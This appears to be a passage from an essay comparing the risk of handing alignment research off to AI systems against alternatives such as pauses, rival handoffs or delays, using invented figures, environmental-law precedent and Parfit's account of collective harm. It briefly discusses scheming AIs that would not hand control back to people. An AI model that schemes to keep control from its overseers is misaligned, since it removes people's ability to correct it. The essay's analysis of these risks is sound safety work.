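*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives reasons why AIs might return decisions to people after a handoff: they might have achieved a limited goal, decided the handoff had been a mistake, or found they couldn't make more capable successors trustworthy. Even misaligned AIs might hand back control if they knew they were misaligned and were honest about it. Redwood Research wants the AIs to keep options open and leave long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth, to people.

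For this to work, people must still be able to take over. A commenter on *Three thoughts* warned that institutions could continue to exist formally while the people in them lost the necessary skills. Reviewing an AI's proposals gives people little practice at developing and carrying out their own, and their reviews could keep sounding competent long after they had lost that ability. The possibility of reversal helps most with honest mistakes, because AIs that were scheming would not intend to hand anything back.

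Waiting can close off options too. A company may never regain a lost lead, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

### What people lose by waiting

The table includes deaths from catastrophes but leaves out the people AI might have saved. Carlsmith puts deaths from all causes at about 60 million a year, or 600 million over a ten-year pause. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, each percentage point of risk would represent 80 million expected deaths. The pause's risk is 2.6 points lower than the handoff's, so it would prevent about 210 million expected deaths from catastrophe.

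So if handing over now would prevent more than about 35% of the deaths during those ten years, it would save more of the people alive today than waiting would, despite the higher risk of catastrophe. The one-year delay is much easier to justify. About 60 million people would die during the year, but the 4-point reduction in risk is worth about 320 million lives, so the delay would save more people even if AI could have prevented every death that year.

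Preventing a third of all deaths over a decade would require AI to transform medicine quickly. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would do this, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world. Superintelligence might do much more, but handing off alignment research doesn't guarantee that superintelligence would arrive soon.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure offsets the background risk to civilisation, and the higher one roughly offsets the yearly risk of death for people alive today. The one-year delay in the table reduces the chance of a failed handoff by six percentage points.

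## Which alternative is the fair one to compare with?

With the invented figures, the same handoff is about 22 percentage points safer than human-paced research and 4 points more dangerous than a handoff a year later. Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions, and people often use the answer to one as if it settled another.

### Three standards

People can compare a handoff with what would happen by default, with the best option the decision-maker has, or with what a well-coordinated world would do. The table applies each standard to a company considering a handoff now, at a total risk of 19.25%.

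| Standard | What it helps with | Baseline in this example | Risk | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Forecasting what a handoff would change | A less careful rival hands off instead | 30% | −10.75 |
| Best available option | Deciding what to do | The company hands off a year later | 15.3% | +4.0 |
| Well-coordinated world | Judging who is to blame for the danger | A worldwide ten-year pause that can't collapse | 5.9% | +13.3 |

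The default is the right baseline for someone who has to prepare for whatever happens, such as a civil defence planner. It is a poor baseline for the company, because a handoff can be safer than the default and still be more dangerous than something else the company could do. An executive who looked only at the first row of the table would hand off immediately and never consider waiting a year.

The best available alternative is the right baseline for deciding whether to hand off alignment research to AI. If a handoff is safer than that alternative, it is safer than the others too.

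A well-coordinated world is a much higher standard. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be restraining AI a lot, even if this hurt some people who would benefit from having it sooner. The 13.3 points measure how much danger people accept by failing to cooperate. That matters to voters and governments, but the company can't use the figure to decide what to do, because it can't bring about a well-coordinated world alone.

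### Who is deciding?

A company can't choose a worldwide pause. In the example it can still choose narrow assistance or a later handoff, and both are safer than handing off now. But if a rival is so close that either option would let it win, the company can only stop alone or continue at human pace, and the handoff is at least 10.75 points safer than those. Two executives who agree about their own AI could therefore disagree about the handoff because they disagree about how close the rival is.

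The US and Chinese governments can choose to attempt a pause, but the attempt might fail. If failure lets a less careful developer hand off first, at a 30% risk, then attempting a pause is safer than an immediate handoff only if it has at least about an 80% chance of succeeding. If failure instead leaves the original handoff available at the same risk as before, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. So governments need to know how much a failed attempt would raise the risk, as well as how likely they are to succeed.

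A safety team inside a company may be unable to stop the handoff or start a pause. For that team, the useful comparison is between a handoff with its work and one without it. If its tests cut the chance of a failed handoff from 15% to 12%, the total risk falls from 19.25% to 16.4%. The team can do this work and still think the company is making a mistake.

A company can help change these options by publishing evidence of danger, supporting a law that binds its rivals, or promising to stop if the others do. Carlsmith points out that political will could grow dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they wanted to. A company that says it has no alternative should therefore explain what it has done to create one.

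### A precedent in environmental law

US agencies have long had to compare their plans with doing nothing. Before an agency takes an action that would significantly affect the environment, it has to publish a statement of the effects and the alternatives. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as amended to July 2025, requires this statement to analyse any environmental damage from not going ahead, under a "no action alternative", so the agency can't assume that doing nothing is harmless.

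The White House office that oversees these reviews explained the term in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981). It gave "no action" two meanings:

- **Continuing present management.** If an agency is updating a plan for land it already manages, "no action" means carrying on under the existing plan. The Council called a comparison with no management at all "a useless academic exercise".
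- **Not going ahead with the project.** If someone proposes a new project, "no action" means that the project doesn't happen.

"No handoff" is ambiguous in the same way. Executives who reject a handoff plan and change nothing else are continuing present management, which may end in an unplanned handoff. If they mean that no handoff will happen at all, they have to say what will stop an unplanned one from happening gradually.

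The Council also told agencies to count what other people would predictably do. If refusing permission for a railway to a facility would lead someone to build a road, the agency had to include the extra lorries in its "no action" alternative. An AI company can similarly argue that its own "no action" alternative should include a rival's handoff, but it needs evidence that the handoff is predictable and not merely possible.

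Agencies even had to analyse reasonable alternatives they had no power to carry out, partly because Congress and the president might act on the analysis. They had to examine every alternative about as thoroughly as the proposal itself. A company that followed this example would include a worldwide pause in its published comparison, even though only governments could choose it.

The law also shows how a decision-maker can rig a comparison. Alternatives have to meet the proposal's "purpose and need", and the agency defines that purpose. An AI company that defined its purpose as staying in the lead while making its next model safe would rule out most forms of restraint before comparing any alternatives.

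The Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn this guidance. According to its page *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*, it has also rescinded the regulations that the guidance explained, through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026. The "no action" clause is in the Act itself, so neither change removed it. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) announced a new permitting law on 3 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which summarizes the bill as introduced, lists mainly changes of terminology and technical standards for the section that contains the clause, so the clause has probably survived. The bill also gave agencies 180 days to revise their procedures, so they may soon apply the clause differently.

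### Two unfair comparisons

An opponent of handoffs might compare a handoff by a real company, with rivals close behind, to a pause that every government obeys. A supporter might compare a handoff after years of careful testing to a pause that governments design badly and soon abandon. Each compares the best version of their preferred option with a worse version of the other.

The next table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. A handoff has a 5% chance of failing if the company prepares it well, 15% in the realistic case and 40% if the company bungles it. The chance that the pause collapses is 0%, 30% or 80%. The rest of the calculation is the same as before. Positive numbers mean that the handoff is more dangerous.

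| | Ideal pause (5.9% risk) | Realistic pause (16.6%) | Bungled pause (34.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-prepared handoff (9.75% risk)** | +3.8 | −6.9 | −24.7 |
| **Realistic handoff (19.25%)** | +13.3 | +2.6 | −15.2 |
| **Bungled handoff (43%)** | +37.1 | +26.4 | +8.5 |

If the handoff and the alternative are done equally well, the handoff is about 3 to 9 points more dangerous. Comparing one done well with the other done badly could make the handoff look 37 points more dangerous or 25 points safer.

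Sometimes the two options deserve different assumptions. A company that has tested its AI for years may be better prepared for a handoff than governments are for a treaty they have barely discussed. But anyone who argues this should judge both options by the same kind of evidence, such as how similar organisations have performed under similar pressure.

Carlsmith thinks the case for ideal restraint is strong and that the hard questions are about restraint in practice. The same distinction applies to handoffs. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, says that in an ideal world developers would have plenty of time at every stage and would need something like a safety case before making their AI more capable, but thinks this is unlikely. Estimates of the risk of a real handoff therefore shouldn't assume those conditions.

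### Weighting several baselines

Usually no one knows which alternative would follow if a company refused to hand off. The company can then weight each one by its likelihood:

risk of refusing = P₁ × R₁ + P₂ × R₂ + P₃ × R₃ + …

Each *P* is the chance of one alternative and each *R* is its risk. Suppose the company expects the following:

- a 50% chance that a rival hands off, at a 30% risk
- a 30% chance that the whole industry keeps to narrow assistance, at a 15.5% risk
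- a 20% chance that governments arrange a pause, at a 16.6% risk

The risk of refusing is then 23%, so the handoff is 3.7 points safer.

This is better than picking whichever baseline suits the argument, but the weights have to describe what would happen *if the company refused*. A general forecast of the industry is unsuitable because the forecaster has probably assumed that the company will go ahead. Suppose the company refuses publicly and explains why its AI failed the tests. If this raises the chance of a pause to 50% and lowers the chance of a rival's handoff to 20%, the risk of refusing falls to 19%. The company's own handoff is now slightly more dangerous than refusing, although the risk of each alternative has not changed.

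A refusal could also have the opposite effect if, for example, a rival rushed to take the lead. The company has to estimate how others would respond to its refusal, which is harder than forecasting what they are likely to do in general. The difference may not matter for a small company with little influence, but it could be decisive for one of the two or three leaders.

The problem gets worse when decision-makers are forecasting each other's choices. Suppose two governments each control a leading company. Each faces a 19.25% risk if it hands off, a 30% risk if only the other does, and a 16.6% risk if both refuse and agree to a pause. Each would then minimise its risk by handing off if it thought the other was more than about 20% likely to do so. As in the race between two countries, what both sides expect is what happens, although Carlsmith adds that a country makes cooperation more likely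 by credibly showing that it is willing to do its part. When forecasts depend on each other, weighting can't show which outcome to aim for. The governments need to compare the outcomes they could reach together, and in this example a pause is safer.

### If someone else would have done it anyway

Many philosophers use a counterfactual account of harm, in which an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. This is the same kind of comparison as the risk difference, and it works well in ordinary cases. If a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian would have been better off if the driver had stopped.

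The counterfactual account works badly when someone else would have caused the same damage. Suppose a company's handoff leads to human extinction, and a rival's handoff would have done the same a month later. On this account, the company has deprived everyone of only a month of life, and the rival has harmed no one because it never got the chance. The account therefore seems to attribute almost none of the harm of extinction to either company.

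The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, since the other shot would have killed them anyway. Parfit answered that the two harm the victim *together*, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He held responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

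The same reasoning applies to a race between AI companies. If each company would have gone ahead even if the others had refused, no single company could have prevented the catastrophe by refusing, but all of them together could have. So a well-coordinated world is a useful baseline for judging blame. A company can't excuse itself just by pointing to its rivals, because they could make the same excuse.

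Blame still doesn't settle what one company should do when its rivals won't stop. If its own handoff carries a 19.25% risk and a rival's carries 30%, refusing leaves everyone in more danger. One reason to refuse anyway is an unwillingness to destroy humanity oneself. Carlsmith mentions another, which is to follow the policy you hope everyone in your position would follow, even if you don't expect them to. People who care only about the outcome would reject both reasons unless the refusal influenced someone.

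The comparison's starting date matters too. A company might spend years racing, help defeat every proposed regulation, and then find that a rushed handoff is the safest option left. It could be right to choose the handoff and still deserve blame for having so few options.

### A halt, a rushed handoff, or both kinds of work

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a halt as an option for humanity. They think anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will kill everyone, so it makes little difference which company does it or how carefully. Suppose the risk is 95% on every course without a halt and 20% with one. Then it isn't reassuring that a handoff is "no worse than the default", but each percentage point added to the chance of a halt reduces the overall risk by 0.75 points. Someone with these beliefs can reasonably spend all their effort on a halt even if it is unlikely.

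Opponents of restraint often call it unrealistic. Carlsmith replies that if humanity can survive only by slowing down, people who refuse to consider slowing down are in effect planning to die. Infeasibility is a good reason for a company not to count on a halt, but a weaker one for governments, since their actions largely determine whether a halt is feasible.

Greenblatt thinks a rushed handoff is probably the best strategy left for a developer that can't get more time, but doesn't argue for this in the post. Greenblatt sets aside emulated minds and a pause of several decades partly because they seem harder to achieve. Since the claim is about the best available option, a critic would have to show that the developer could get more time or has a safer option. Showing that a long pause would be safer isn't enough. The claim doesn't support a developer that could slow down and chooses not to.

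Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore mostly addressing a different decision from Greenblatt's. Governments could try to arrange a halt while a company prepared in case those efforts failed. The two positions still conflict, because preparing for a handoff takes money and researchers that could go towards a halt, and it may lead people to believe a halt isn't necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect the rushed handoff to fail.

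Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that both restraint and automated alignment research deserve serious effort. Carlsmith wants people to "build the brakes", meaning to develop the ability to slow AI down in case stronger evidence shows they need to, which is worth doing even for someone who isn't yet sure that a slowdown is necessary. But Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would have the AI safety community nearly abandon technical work to campaign for restraint. People will need to know how to make automated researchers safe if restraint fails, and also if it succeeds, unless they intend to do the research without AI.

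Carlsmith also accepts that the available forms of restraint could be worse than going ahead, even with a significant risk of misalignment, for example because they concentrate power. People who support restraint in principle therefore still have to judge each proposal by what it would do in practice.
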